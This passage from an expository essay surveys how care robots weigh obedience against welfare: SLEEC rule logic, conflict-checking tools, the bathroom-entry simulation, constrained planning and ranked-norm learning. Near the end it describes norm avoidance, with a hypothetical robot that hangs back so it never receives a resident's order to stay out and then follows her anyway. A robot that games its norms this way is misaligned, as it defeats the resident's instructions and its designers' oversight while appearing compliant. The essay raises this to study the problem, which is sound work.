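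In the table example, a person could change the robot's decision by telling it something, but under the curtain rule the robot will still refuse if the resident says she knows she is undressed and doesn't mind. Only high distress changes the outcome, so a resident who learns how the robot behaves has a reason to shout. The rule also doesn't let the robot suggest an alternative, although a robot built to dress people could easily offer to finish dressing her first. Both gaps are easy to fix, but it is harder to decide whether a robot should protect a capable adult's privacy against her own wishes at all.

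### The curtain rule in logic

Engineers cannot run an English sentence on a robot. Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2024), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, show how to translate SLEEC rules into propositional logic, in which every statement is either true or false. For the curtain rule, which they place in a nursing home, they need three variables that the robot learns from its sensors:

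- a: the resident asks it to open the curtains;
- d: she is dressed;
- h: she is highly distressed.

Another three stand for its obligations:

- o: to open the curtains;
- n: not to open them;
- s: to say why it can't.

The rule then becomes

(a ∧ ¬¬d → o) ∧ (a ∧ ¬d ∧ ¬h → n ∧ s) ∧ (a ∧ ¬d ∧ h → o).

The double negation ¬¬d means "dressed". Troquard and colleagues keep it to show the origin of the first part, which applies when the exception "not dressed" is false. The three sensor variables can combine in eight ways.

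| She asks | She is dressed | She is highly distressed | What the robot must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | Open the curtains |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Open the curtains |
| Yes | No | No | Keep them closed and say why |
| Yes | No | Yes | Open the curtains |
| No | Yes or no | Yes or no | Nothing under this rule (four cases) |

The robot refuses in only one of the eight cases. If she later asks why, a nurse can trace the refusal to two facts: she was undressed, and the robot did not register high distress. The nurse can challenge either one.

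The formula is also useful when the robot cannot tell whether she is dressed. If she is highly distressed, the robot doesn't need to know, because it must open the curtains in both cases. If she is not highly distressed, the formula requires only that the robot either open them or keep them closed and explain, so the robot has to find out whether she is dressed.

Troquard and colleagues also write the rule in two logic-programming languages, Prolog and Answer Set Programming. These versions handle missing information differently, by treating any statement the program cannot establish as false. If the camera fails, the program has no record that the resident is dressed, so it treats her as undressed. If the distress detector also fails, it treats her as calm. The robot then refuses a resident who is fully dressed and very upset. An engineer can prevent this by adding a separate value for "unknown"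 and a rule for handling it.

### Why "unless" is not "either/or"

Troquard and colleagues argue that "unless" does not express an exclusive choice, so "the robot opens the curtains unless she is undressed" can be true even if the robot opens them while she is undressed. Their example is Ana, who attends a meeting unless she is in Rome. Listeners infer that she won't attend if she is in Rome, but a speaker can add, without contradiction, that she may still join remotely. The inference therefore comes from the conversation and is not part of what the sentence means.

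They adopt a weaker definition from the philosopher W. V. O. Quine:

A unless B = (¬B → A).

If B is false, A holds. If B is true, the sentence leaves A open. SLEEC rules fill the gap by adding "in which case":

A unless B, in which case C = (¬B → A) ∧ (B → C).

The difference matters once a rule has two exceptions. On the exclusive reading, the first "unless" would forbid the robot to open the curtains whenever the resident is undressed, but the second exception requires it to open them if she is undressed and highly distressed. The rule would contradict itself in the case the second exception was meant to cover.

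Under Quine's definition, "A unless B" is equivalent to "A or B", so the two parts can swap places without changing the meaning. Adding "in which case" after B makes the order matter, so an engineer who reorders the exceptions may change what the robot does.

### Finding conflicts in advance

Rules that each make sense can still conflict. Townsend and colleagues give another curtain rule, under which the robot closes the curtains when dressing the person unless the room is on the third floor or higher. Suppose a highly distressed resident on the ground floor asks for the curtains to be open while the robot is dressing her. Under the earlier rule, the robot opens them. The English wording of the second rule doesn't specify whether the robot must keep the curtains closed while dressing her or only close them once before starting. The robot can obey both rules only if closing them once is enough.

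The two rules also produce an odd result on the fifth floor, where the robot may dress her with the curtains open. If the curtains are closed and she asks the robot to open them, it refuses because she is undressed. A program that looks only for logical contradictions would miss this problem, because the robot can follow both rules.

Such a program needs information about which actions exclude each other. In Troquard and colleagues' translation, the obligation to open the curtains and the obligation not to open them are separate variables, and the formula allows both to be true. A program can report a conflict between them only after an engineer specifies that they are incompatible.

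Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, describe tools that also take account of time. Their example is a home-care robot with these two rules, among others:

- When the smoke alarm goes off, call emergency support within two minutes.
- When the person is lying on the floor, call emergency support within four minutes, unless the person does not assent, in which case do not call for four minutes.

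Suppose a user falls, tells the robot not to call anyone, and the smoke alarm goes off a minute later. One rule requires the robot to call by the third minute after the fall, but another forbids it to call until the fourth. The SLEEC-TK toolkit finds such conflicts by translating each rule into a description of the sequences of events it permits, with a marker for each unit of time. It then searches for situations in which no robot could obey both rules. It also finds rules that another rule makes redundant.

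Calinescu and colleagues suggest shortening the ban on calling to one minute. This removes the conflict, but the robot then has to respect her refusal of help for only one minute instead of four, even when there is no fire. An exception for smoke alarms would have removed the conflict and kept the four-minute ban at all other times. The tool detects that two rules conflict, but people still have to decide which should take priority.

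Another tool, LEGOS-SLEEC, examines the whole set of rules at once. Users list what the robot must never do and what it must remain able to do, and the tool checks whether the rules prevent the first and permit the second. In the home-care example, it finds that the robot can never call for help when the person is unconscious, because she cannot assent. Calinescu and colleagues repair the rule by applying the ban on calling without assent only when the person is responsive. The robot therefore needs a way to check responsiveness, such as asking "Are you okay?" and looking for a reaction.

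A robot's design can break rules that are themselves sound, so SLEEC-TK can also check a model of the design against the rules. In one design, the robot finishes its current task before it deals with an emergency. The tool produces a sequence of events in which the person falls while the robot is fetching ingredients for a meal, and the call goes out after five minutes instead of four.

### How hard is the checking?

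Troquard and colleagues prove that working out whether a set of SLEEC rules creates a particular obligation is coNP-complete. In the worst case, the time taken by every known method grows exponentially with the number of variables. The curtain rule's three inputs have eight possible combinations, while thirty inputs would have about a billion. The problem remains hard even when each condition and obligation is a single variable or its negation.

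The result is less alarming for a robot in a bedroom than it sounds. The proof allows a variable to be an obligation in one rule and a condition in another, so one answer may depend on all the others. If the robot already knows whether each condition is true, and each rule ends in a list of actions, it only has to look up which clause applies. The problem becomes hard when engineers check every possible situation in advance, or when the robot has to reason with several facts missing.

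One restricted form is provably easy, even for large sets of rules. In this form, every condition is the negation of a variable and every obligation is a plain variable. The curtain rule fits if the engineer chooses the variables "did not ask", "dressed" and "not highly distressed", and treats keeping the curtains closed and explaining why as a single obligation. A set of rules fits only if the same variables work for every rule.

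### Enforcing the rules while the robot works

Most work on SLEEC rules has dealt with writing and checking them. In *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026) built software that applies them while a robot is running. They wrote nine rules for a humanoid robot that helps patients with diabetes follow a diet and exercise programme in a rehabilitation centre. Several rules specify when the robot should refuse. If a patient asks for food outside mealtimes, the robot explains why they can't eat yet, unless their glucose is low. In that case, it gives them an approved snack and informs the nurse. If someone asks for a patient's medical data, the robot shares it unless the patient has not consented or the person asking is not authorised.

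De Sanctis and colleagues record which principles each clause supports and which it sacrifices. Their entry for refusing food between meals lists preventing harm as a gain and dignity and autonomy as losses. A designer using the threshold model would have included those losses in K, the cost of refusing. The entry names them but doesn't show how much weight the designers gave them.

The enforcement software is separate from the programs that plan the robot's tasks. It repeats a cycle of four steps:

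1. It turns sensor readings into conditions, such as "the patient is not exercising".
2. It checks which rules apply.
3. It selects the obligations they create.
4. It passes these to the robot as tasks, which take priority over whatever the robot had planned.

Because the rules are in a separate file, staff can replace them without rewriting the rest of the software or stopping the robot, for example to change the food rule for a new patient or a different ward. Calinescu and colleagues note that a robot may learn a person's social and cultural preferences only after it starts work. They consider it an unsolved problem to adapt the rules without losing the guarantees from earlier checks.

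De Sanctis and colleagues tested the software on 750 randomly generated situations, and it selected the correct obligation every time. It took 76 milliseconds on average and never more than 104, a delay that hardly matters for a robot that fetches meals. They also tried artificial sets of up to 1,200 clauses and found that evaluation time grew roughly with the square of the number of clauses. For sets as large as the biggest they found in earlier work, evaluation still took only about 15 milliseconds.

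In these tests, a program supplied the conditions, so the robot never had to judge whether a patient was tired or distressed. The researchers also demonstrated one rule on ARI, a real humanoid robot. ARI showed a patient the next exercise and, when the situation changed, asked on its screen whether the patient wanted to rest, stop or continue. The prototype cannot yet handle time limits, although that rule requires a minute's rest between exercises.

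The same exercise rule shows why a perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks. When a patient stops exercising, the robot waits a minute and shows the next exercise. If the patient has done too few repetitions, it encourages them instead. If it has already encouraged them, it asks what they want to do, and if the patient also has a physical problem, it suspends the session and alerts the nurse. Each exception applies only if all the earlier ones do too. So if a patient stops halfway because of knee pain, the robot will encourage them first and alert the nurse only afterwards.

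De Sanctis and colleagues chose this order to avoid unnecessary interruptions. They say that severe problems belong in the robot's main program, outside the SLEEC rules. That may be sensible, but the 750 tests could not have shown whether it is, because they compared the software's choices with the rules. Encouraging the injured patient would therefore have counted as correct.

Evidence about the rules themselves comes from interviews with four academic experts who had all published on SLEEC methods. No patients or nurses took part. The experts found the rules generally clear and correct and suggested improvements. One, for instance, proposed a rule for patients who complain of being tired. The robot now encourages these patients unless they prefer to exercise in silence.

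### Unforeseen cases and yes-or-no answers

Townsend and colleagues accept that no list of exceptions will be complete. They note that the curtain rule lacks an exception for nighttime with the lights off, when the robot could open the curtains without exposing an undressed resident. They cite Alan Turing, who wrote in 1950 that nobody could produce rules for what a person should do in every conceivable situation.

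The enforcement software cannot detect a missing rule. De Sanctis and colleagues assume that the rules are complete, so they call a robot's state "ethics-respectful" when none of its rules calls for action. If a rule is missing, the robot may do something wrong without triggering any rule, and the software will treat its behavior as acceptable.

In an unforeseen case, the robot follows the default set by the rule's first clause. Under the curtain rule it obeys by default, so it will open the curtains even if the rail is loose and about to fall on somebody. Under the food rule it refuses by default, so a patient who missed lunch because of a hospital appointment will get an explanation instead of a meal. The choice of default therefore trades the risk of unforeseen harm against the risk of false refusals.

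Defenders of explicit rules argue that people can add an exception after each failure and use the tools to check the new rule against the old ones. LEGOS-SLEEC can also find gaps before anybody gets hurt, though only for dangers that someone has thought to list. If the people consulted cannot agree on workable rules, Calinescu and colleagues would cancel the robot, which they consider a good outcome. Numerical models can also leave things out, as the missing phone in Mohammed's bag and the missing feature for spilled tea showed, and an omission is easier to find in written rules than in a table of learned weights.

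Yes-or-no conditions cause a different problem when what they test varies by degree. The Normative Requirements Repository's *DressAssist (Assisted-Care Dressing)* describes how the dressing robot would use machine learning to recognise distress from the person's speech and facial expressions. Such a detector typically produces a score, and somebody has to decide how high it must be to count as "highly distressed". The robot would refuse to open the curtains for a resident who scores just below that threshold, even though it would comply if her score were slightly higher.

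Suppose the score is a reliable probability of high distress. Suppose also, for illustration, that opening the curtains when an undressed resident is calm has a loss of 1, and keeping them closed when she is highly distressed has a loss of 4. The robot should then open them whenever the probability is above 1/(1 + 4), or 0.2. If an engineer leaves the cut-off at the software's default of 0.5, the robot will refuse many requests that it ought to grant. The group that wrote the rule decided that distress outweighs privacy, but the engineer has decided by how much by setting the cut-off, probably without realizing it.

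The best reply is to write the cut-off into the rule, where everyone can see it. De Sanctis and colleagues do this for temperature by counting a room as too warm at 26°C. A group could do the same for distress and add a middle range in which the robot asks the resident what is wrong. The rule would then contain a version of the threshold from the first section, and the group would have to say how much worse one mistake is than the other. Designers who want a robot to bend a rule when that would benefit the person have to make the same comparison.

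## Weighing obedience against welfare and other values

Under a written rule, an instruction binds the robot unless an exception applies. Other researchers treat obedience as one of several values to weigh. Doing what a resident says respects her autonomy, but her health also matters, and she may need the robot's battery to last until evening. The robot scores each available action on all of these and picks the best overall. The hard part is choosing the numbers for these scores. The threshold model in the first section handled this trade-off with a single number, K.

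### A robot that reminds people to take their medicine

Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, want ethicists to supply the numbers indirectly, by judging particular cases. They start from prima facie duties, each of which binds unless a stronger duty overrides it. In *Toward ethical intelligent autonomous healthcare agents*, they score each action on every duty, positively if the action satisfies the duty and negatively if it violates it.

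Suppose a patient refuses his medicine, and the robot can either notify an overseer, such as a nurse, or keep quiet. Notifying prevents some harm but goes against his wishes, so it scores +1 for minimising harm and −1 for respecting autonomy. Keeping quiet scores the reverse. Subtracting the second pair of scores from the first gives (2, −2), so notifying is two degrees better on harm and two degrees worse on autonomy. Choosing between them requires an ethical judgment about which matters more. In this case the judgment is that preventing harm does, so the robot should notify the overseer.

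*GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) describes a program that turns such verdicts into a general principle. The program starts by treating all actions as equally good, which contradicts any case where ethicists prefer one action. It then tightens the principle step by step until it fits every verdict. For example, the case above can be combined with one in which skipping a dose does no harm and the right answer is to keep quiet. Under one principle that fits both, an action is preferable if it is at least one degree better on harm, or if it is no more than one degree worse on either harm or autonomy.

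With more cases and a third duty, to benefit the patient, the program produced a principle for medication reminders. The robot should notify the overseer if notifying is, compared with keeping quiet,

- at least one degree better on harm; or
- at least three degrees better on benefit; or
- no more than one degree worse on harm, three on benefit and one on autonomy.

Scores for harm and autonomy run from −1 to +1, and scores for benefit from −2 to +2. Suppose a tablet would do the patient a little good, so notifying scores +1 on benefit and staying silent scores −1. If no harm is at stake, the differences are 0 for harm, 2 for benefit and −2 for autonomy. These meet none of the conditions, so the robot respects his refusal. If the tablet would do him a lot of good, the difference in benefit is 4 and the robot notifies.

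The program keeps its principles as general as the training cases allow, sometimes with odd results. Notifying meets the third condition even when it is somewhat worse than silence on all three duties. Presumably no ethicist would defend that, but no training case ruled it out. An ethicist who noticed the problem could add a case that rules it out.

A simpler design would give each duty a fixed weight and add up the scores, but Anderson and Anderson report an earlier proof that fixed weights can't capture every relationship between duties. *Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems*, by Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, covers a later version of the robot and scores six actions on seven duties, including keeping the battery charged and honouring commitments. In its example, an unweighted total can't separate reminding the patient, recharging and looking for a task, which each total −1. The principle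 picks the reminder, the only action that honours a commitment. Notifying someone scores −2 for autonomy, the lowest score in the table.

Anderson and Anderson also wrote a scenario about a robot in an assisted living facility. A resident is busy talking and says he will take his medicine later. The robot accepts this because little is at stake. By the second reminder, a doctor has warned that the resident will soon be in a lot of pain without the medicine. He ignores the robot, so it explains the problem, and when he still doesn't respond, it tells a nurse. The harm score has changed between the two reminders, though his attitude hardly has. The robot never forces him to take the medicine, and its only deviation is telling the nurse.

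To test the program, Anderson and Anderson put 28 questions from four areas to five ethicists, who agreed with it on 123 of 140 answers, or 88%. One of the five, the project's own ethicist, agreed every time, while the other four agreed on 85% of answers. About three-fifths of the questions were cases the program had learned from, so the 88% figure is weaker evidence of how it would handle new situations. Still, a majority of the ethicists agreed with the program on every question.

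The most disagreement was over whether a health worker should try again to change a patient's mind about treatment or accept the decision as final. Anderson and Anderson believe that machines shouldn't make decisions on which ethicists disagree, so they would probably keep robots out of this one. But a medication robot that reminds a resident again after he has said no is already trying to change his mind, so it is hard to see how such a robot could avoid this decision for long.

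### The bathroom dilemma

In the medication example, a doctor can say what harm a missed dose will do. Ramanayake and Nallur (2022), in *Pro-Social Rule Breaking as a Benchmark of Ethical Intelligence in Socio-Technical Systems*, describe a case in which the robot can't tell whether anything is wrong. An elderly woman has told her robot that the bathroom is private. Her visits last ten minutes on average, with a standard deviation of five minutes, and she has now been inside for more than fifteen. The robot has to decide when to break her rule and check on her.

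Their approach comes from research on "pro-social rule breaking", in which people deliberately break a rule to help somebody. For example, a lecturer who normally penalises late work may waive the penalty for a bereaved student. They argue that a robot needs the same ability, because its rules will have gaps.

Ramanayake and Nallur (2023) simulated the dilemma in *Implementing Pro-Social Rule Bending in an Elder-Care Robot Environment*. The resident lives alone, and the robot follows her to record her daily activities, which may reveal cognitive problems. As she goes into the bathroom, she tells it not to follow. It can stay outside, go in, or go to its charging station. Every 30 simulated seconds, it calculates how each option would affect her autonomy, her wellbeing, and its own availability.

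The autonomy score is

- +1 if the robot obeys an instruction;
- 0 if she has given none;
- −0.7 if it disobeys;
- −1 if it physically restrains her.

On this scale, restraining her is only 0.3 worse than disobeying her, while disobeying is 1.7 worse than obeying.

For wellbeing, going to the place where the robot last saw her scores a fixed 0.7. Every other option scores

W = 2 / (1 + e^x) − 1, where x = h(1 − t)(T − (T̄ + σ)) / 2 and t = 1 / (1 + e^(p − 2)).

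T is the number of steps since the robot lost sight of her. T̄ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of her visits, 20 and 10 steps. Her health score h lies between 0 and 1, and p is the number of past emergencies. With h = 1 and p = 0, W starts at about 0.7 and reaches 0 after fifteen minutes. It then approaches −1 without reaching it.

Availability depends on the battery, so it matters when the robot decides whether to charge. It doesn't affect the choice between going in and staying out, because it adds the same amount to both.

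Ramanayake and Nallur compared three robots. One follows rules, including a rule that keeps it out of a room until the resident lifts her ban. Another, a utilitarian robot, adds up each action's scores, weighting autonomy and wellbeing equally, and chooses the action with the highest total.

The third robot follows the rules unless expert opinion and its own "character" both support breaking one. For expert opinion, it finds the three stored cases most like the present one and looks up what experts thought of the same action in those cases. Its character is a set of weights from 1 to 10, one for each value, set here at 9 for wellbeing and 3 each for autonomy and availability. An experienced elder-care practitioner checked the stored cases.

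| Case | Rule-following robot | Utilitarian robot | Rule-bending robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Ordinary 10-minute visit | Stays out | Stays out | Stays out |
| 2. She never comes out | Stays out | Goes in at step 271 | Goes in at step 43 |
| 3. She takes 20 minutes but is fine | Stays out | Stays out | Goes in at step 43 |
| 4. 10-minute visit, battery at 8% | Goes to charge at step 26 | Goes to charge at step 1, to where it last saw her at 9, to charge at 36, and back again at 44 | Goes to charge at step 26, then to where it last saw her at 47 |
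| 5. 10-minute visit, three past emergencies | Stays out | Goes in at step 82 | Goes in at step 23 |

The steps seem to be counted from the start of the simulation, before she reaches the bathroom. Otherwise the robot in case 3 would arrive at step 43, after she had left at step 40.

Ramanayake and Nallur conclude that the rule-bending robot handles unusual situations best. In case 2, it checks on the woman after about fifteen minutes, while the rule-following robot would leave her on the floor indefinitely. In case 4, the utilitarian robot immediately leaves her to charge its battery, while the rule-bending robot stays near her for as long as it can. They count case 3 as a failure because the robot violates her autonomy without benefiting anyone.

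### Why the utilitarian robot waits so long

Waiting until step 271, more than two hours into the simulation, makes the utilitarian robot look absurd. The delay comes from the chosen numbers. Going in scores −0.7 for autonomy and 0.7 for wellbeing, a total of 0. Staying out scores 1 + W. Since W never quite reaches −1, staying out always scores more than 0, so by these equations the robot should never go in.

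By step 271, however, the two options differ by only about a millionth. The program presumably treats this as a tie, in which case the robot goes back to its usual job of following the resident. The same explanation fits the entry in case 5. If the program ignores differences of less than a millionth, and the robot loses sight of the resident about 15 steps into the run, the equations predict both entries to within about a step. But a resident who stayed for only ten minutes in case 5 would have left long before step 82, so something in that entry must be wrong.

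Small changes to the scores would have made the utilitarian robot look quite sensible:

- If disobeying scored −0.6 instead of −0.7, it would go in about 40 minutes after losing sight of her.
- If obeying scored 0 instead of 1, it would go in after 15 minutes.
- If wellbeing counted three times as much as autonomy, it would go in after about 13 minutes.

The last change is the closest to a fair comparison, since the rule-bending robot's character is set to 9 for wellbeing and 3 for autonomy. The match isn't exact, because those numbers set thresholds and don't multiply the scores. The simulation therefore compares two sets of priorities at least as much as two ways of reasoning, and gives little evidence that adding up values is a bad method.

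The wellbeing formula also gives odd results. After ten minutes, W is 0.29 for a resident with no past emergencies and 0.95 for one who has had three. Past emergencies make the curve steeper, which raises W before fifteen minutes and lowers it afterwards. If low health scores mean poor health, then poor health makes the curve flatter, so W would fall more slowly for a frail resident than for a healthy one. Ramanayake and Nallur warn that they made these functions for the simulator and that a real robot would need more accurate ones.

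### Going in when nothing is wrong

The resident has collapsed in case 2 and is merely slow in case 3, but the robot has the same information in both until she comes out in case 3. A robot that enters in time in case 2 will therefore also enter needlessly in case 3.

If the lengths of the woman's visits follow a normal distribution, about one ordinary visit in six lasts longer than fifteen minutes, and the robot would walk in on her each time even though she had told it to stay out.

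To decide whether that is worthwhile, the robot needs the probability that she has fallen, which W doesn't supply. Suppose, for illustration, that on one visit in a thousand she falls and can't get up. Bayes' rule then gives

- 0.6% if she is still inside after 15 minutes;
- 4% after 20 minutes;
- 43% after 25 minutes.

Waiting ten more minutes turns a very weak reason for going in into a strong one. But if she has fallen, she spends those ten minutes on the floor. A designer could combine these probabilities with the harms of a late rescue and a needless entry, as in the first section, to calculate a waiting time that a nurse or the resident could challenge.

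Case 5 deserves more criticism than it has received. Ramanayake and Nallur present the robot's early entry into the bathroom as the right response to the resident's history of emergencies, but her stay is listed as an ordinary ten minutes, and the robot goes in before that time is up. By the standard they apply to case 3, it violates her autonomy without any benefit. A history of emergencies does make a fall more likely, and some residents would welcome the company. But if the robot enters early on every visit, a woman who has had three emergencies can no longer use the bathroom alone.

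The robot cannot knock, call through the door, ring a relative or send for a carer. Being able to knock would remove most of the dilemma, because an answer from inside would settle the question without risking anyone's privacy. A resident who didn't answer might be deaf or annoyed, but her silence would still give the robot better grounds for going in.

### Robots with adjustable characters

Ramanayake and Nallur (2024) then made the robot's character adjustable. They argue that ethical requirements vary too much from place to place for any single robot to suit every home. In a later talk, *A Virtuous Care-Robot*, Nallur describes how this works for a robot that reminds people to take their medicine.

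When a resident hasn't taken a dose, the robot can record this, remind her again or alert a care worker. Recording it gets a mildly positive autonomy score, while alerting someone counts as disobedience. Each follow-up after the first reminder lowers the autonomy score further. The wellbeing score depends on how many doses she has already missed and how important the drug is, with painkillers ranked lowest, then blood-pressure tablets, then insulin.

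Nallur compared four robot characters, which differed in the weight they gave autonomy and wellbeing and in how much risk they accepted. Changing these settings could greatly change what the robot did, although extreme settings didn't produce extreme behaviour. This is partly because, by design, the character affects the outcome only when the rules and the experts' opinion conflict. If both favour alerting a care worker, the robot does so regardless of the weight its character gives autonomy.

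Two ethicists rated the robots' behaviour on a five-point scale and were favourable overall, but one considered it unacceptable to keep asking a resident to take her medicine. In a case involving a drug of medium importance and two missed doses, the other gave only a neutral rating to the two robots with the greatest concern for autonomy. Both robots had followed the rules, but this ethicist expected robots with that character to side with the resident even against expert opinion, which the design doesn't allow.

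Nallur also reports a study with care workers and older adults in which a hidden operator controlled the robot. On average, trust rose significantly more for robots that could bend rules, though the talk gives no figures. In simulations, the robots coped better with unfamiliar situations when they had a larger and more varied set of stored cases. They had limited success applying cases from one dilemma to another, so a home that wanted a robot for several tasks would probably need expert opinions on each.

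### Limits instead of weights

If obedience has only a weight, something else can always outweigh it. A designer who thinks that some things should never be traded can set a limit. Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein (2021), in *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making*, do this for robots that plan with an MDP, the model of step-by-step choice from the first section. They keep the task and the ethics separate:

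maximise V^π over all policies π, subject to ρ(π).

V^π is the value of policy π for the task alone, and ρ is a moral principle that a policy either satisfies or violates. The robot picks the policy with the highest V^π among those that satisfy ρ.

They offer three ways of writing ρ, each loosely based on an ethical theory. The first lists forbidden states and rules out any action that could lead to one. The second assigns a penalty for neglecting each duty and requires the expected total penalty to stay within a tolerance, τ. The third permits only actions that a moral exemplar has taken in the same state.

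In the bathroom dilemma, a designer could forbid the state in which the robot is in the bathroom against the resident's instructions. The robot would then never go in, like the rule-following robot. If the designer also forbade leaving her unseen for half an hour, no policy could satisfy both limits whenever she stayed too long. Svegliato and colleagues call such a system unrealizable and advise its developers to reconsider the design. This is arguably better than using a weighted sum, which would produce an answer without revealing the conflict.

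Like Briggs and Scheutz's test for possible harm, the first method is too strict for most care work. A tolerance is more flexible. If the designer lets the robot enter uninvited on one ordinary visit in twenty, and visit lengths are again normally distributed, the robot will wait about 18 minutes before entering. The designer then has to decide how often the robot may invade her privacy, rather than how many points her privacy is worth.

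Svegliato and colleagues also measure what compliance costs. Their "price of morality" is the largest amount of task value, over all starting states, that the robot loses by following the principle:

ψ = max over s of |V*(s) − V*ρ(s)|.

The loss from imposing a principle is the difference between V*, the value of the best policy without the principle, and V*ρ, the value of the best policy that satisfies it. One test simulated a self-driving car that had to make three trips across a city. Forbidding dangerous speeds reduced the task's value by between 15% and 20%. Also forbidding normal speed among heavy pedestrian traffic raised the loss to between 21% and 28%. On the first trip, raising the tolerance from 3 to 9 halved the loss from 16% to 8%. A car that had to imitate cautious drivers and avoid highways and crowded places lost 94% of the value on one trip.

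Acting morally makes the car's trip longer. The monitoring robot's task is to look after the resident, so if it must never go in, she is the one harmed when help comes late. A designer would have to report that harm in terms people care about, such as how long she might lie on the floor, because a percentage of task value would mean little to her family.

Keeping the ethics separate also seems to help developers. Seven experts in planning and robotics, none with a background in ethics, tried two ways of making the car meet a set of moral requirements. When they defined duties and a tolerance, every policy met the requirements and was otherwise optimal. When they changed the car's rewards instead, most policies either violated the requirements or were suboptimal in other ways. Defining the duties took 24 minutes on average, compared with 45 for changing the rewards. The sample is small, but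 the errors are the kind one would expect given the utilitarian robot's scores.

Limits don't remove weights entirely, because standard results in optimisation imply that, for a tolerance like this one, some penalty per violation would make the same policy optimal. The designer sets the limit, and the penalty follows from it. The best policy may also involve chance. In one of the driving examples, the car sometimes went fast and sometimes didn't in the same conditions, so as to use up its tolerance exactly. It would be hard to justify a care robot that decided at random whether to enter the bathroom.

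### Learning to respect norms

This kind of planner needs a complete model of its surroundings before it starts. Robots that learn by trial and error don't, but designers usually teach them norms by subtracting points for each violation, so they again have to decide how much weight each norm gets.

Suppose a robot loses 1 point whenever it disobeys an instruction and 20 whenever it leaves a resident in danger. If it can keep a resident out of danger only by disobeying 30 instructions, it scores higher by obeying and leaving the resident in danger, even though its designers meant safety to come first. Raising the larger penalty to 100 solves this case, but not one where the robot must disobey 150 instructions.

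In *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*, Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2025) train agents to follow ranked norms using multi-objective reinforcement learning (MORL), in which an agent learns to pursue several goals at once. Earlier "restraining bolts" penalised a learning agent for breaking norms, but designers found the penalties by trial and error. This made the norms hard to rank, and any change to them meant retraining the agent. The new method treats each norm as a separate goal and calculates each goal's weight from the designers' ranking. It also allows norms to change and has formal guarantees about minimising violations.

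A strict ranking lets care home staff decide whether safety comes before obedience, which they can at least discuss, instead of how many points an ignored instruction is worth, which nobody can answer well. But if safety always comes first, the smallest risk to a resident's health outranks any number of her instructions, and the robot would have to go into the bathroom with her every time, even if she told it not to.

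In *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems*, Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues (2026) found that the ethical behaviour learned through their method also depends on how the values are ranked. The same robot would therefore probably behave differently in two homes that ranked privacy and safety differently.

A learning robot may also find ways around its norms. In the doctoral thesis *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, Alcaraz (2026) notes that penalties alone don't guarantee what an agent has learned, and studies a problem called norm avoidance. An agent may learn to create circumstances in which a norm no longer applies to it, so that it can get the reward without violating the norm.

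The bathroom simulation happens to contain an opening for this. The robot accepts an instruction only when it can see the person who gives it. A learning robot that earned points for recording the resident could discover that if it hangs back until she has gone in, it never receives the order to stay out. It could then follow her without breaking any rule. (Ramanayake and Nallur's robot doesn't learn in this way, so it has no chance to discover the trick.)

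### Who chooses the numbers?

All these methods need someone to supply the values, and designers have chosen different people to do it. Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2018), in *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot*, rely on a consensus of ethicists. They expect agreement because they think people are more likely to agree on how machines should treat us than on how we should treat one another. This is less obviously true of a robot that reports a resident to a nurse than of one that fetches books.

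Ramanayake and Nallur leave the character settings to the person or organisation authorised to set up the robot. In a care home, this would usually be the management, which has its own reasons to fear an undiscovered fall more than an unwelcome visit, because it can be sued over a fall and will rarely hear that a visit was unwelcome.

Svegliato and colleagues leave the choice of moral requirements to developers but ask them to consult the people affected and document what they choose. They suggest that if stakeholders disagree, the robot could follow only policies that satisfy everyone's principles. This gives each stakeholder a veto, so every additional stakeholder can shrink the set of permitted policies, possibly until none remain. Alcaraz instead proposes that artificial advisers argue on behalf of the various stakeholders, and that the robot use their arguments to determine whether a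 norm applies in the situation at hand.

People who live and work in care homes don't seem to share the priorities set in the bathroom simulation, where the robot's value for wellbeing was 9 and its value for autonomy was 3. Interviewees in *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings* (2025) agreed that a resident's autonomy should come before care. One relative said that a robot should motivate a resident to attend therapy but leave the decision to the resident. But on whether residents should go back to their rooms alone, where staff might not find them afterwards, one interviewee said that safety comes first. A single pair of numbers can't represent both views, because the ranking changes with the situation.

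Most of these arrangements leave out the resident herself, who could resolve the bathroom dilemma by telling the robot, "Come and check if I'm not out in twenty minutes." Going in after twenty minutes would then obey her instruction, and staying outside would violate it. On Ramanayake and Nallur's scale, going in would score 1 for autonomy and 0.7 for wellbeing, a total of 1.7.

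## The case for letting a capable person's instruction stand

When the woman in the bathroom tells the robot to check on her after twenty minutes, she has decided for herself how much her privacy matters, so nobody else has to assign it points. Opponents of paternalism, the practice of overruling people for their own good, think her decision should stand even when she chooses badly. John Stuart Mill gave the classic statement in *On Liberty* (1859), arguing that society may use force against a competent adult to prevent harm to others, but not solely for the adult's own good. On this view, a robot may warn a capable resident that it's unsafe to drink whisky with her tablets, but it should pour the whisky if she still wants it.

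Sorell and Draper (2014) defend a similar position in *Robot carers, ethics, and older people*. They wrote an ethical framework for a European project that adapted the Care-O-bot robot as a home companion for frail older people. The framework lists six values: autonomy, independence, enablement, safety, privacy and social connectedness. When these conflict, autonomy normally comes first.

Sorell and Draper start from how we treat younger adults. A forgetful or injured forty-year-old runs her own life and makes her own mistakes. Anyone who wants to treat an eighty-year-old differently has to show that she can no longer make her own decisions, and stiff legs and a worse memory don't show that. If she would rather be bruised for a week than stay in her chair, she should be free to get up. They suggest that she might also be able to switch off the robot's reminders to use her walking frame.

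### What a refusal takes from someone who cannot fetch the item

A robot that declines to pour a drink can be paternalistic even though it doesn't force anybody to do anything, because the effect of a refusal depends on what the person can do next. Sorell and Draper distinguish autonomy, which is choosing for oneself and acting on the choice, from independence, which is being able to act without other people's consent, help or resources. A sailor has chosen his own life but isn't independent, because he needs a shipping company to hire him. An older person may likewise choose what she wants from the kitchen but need help to get it.

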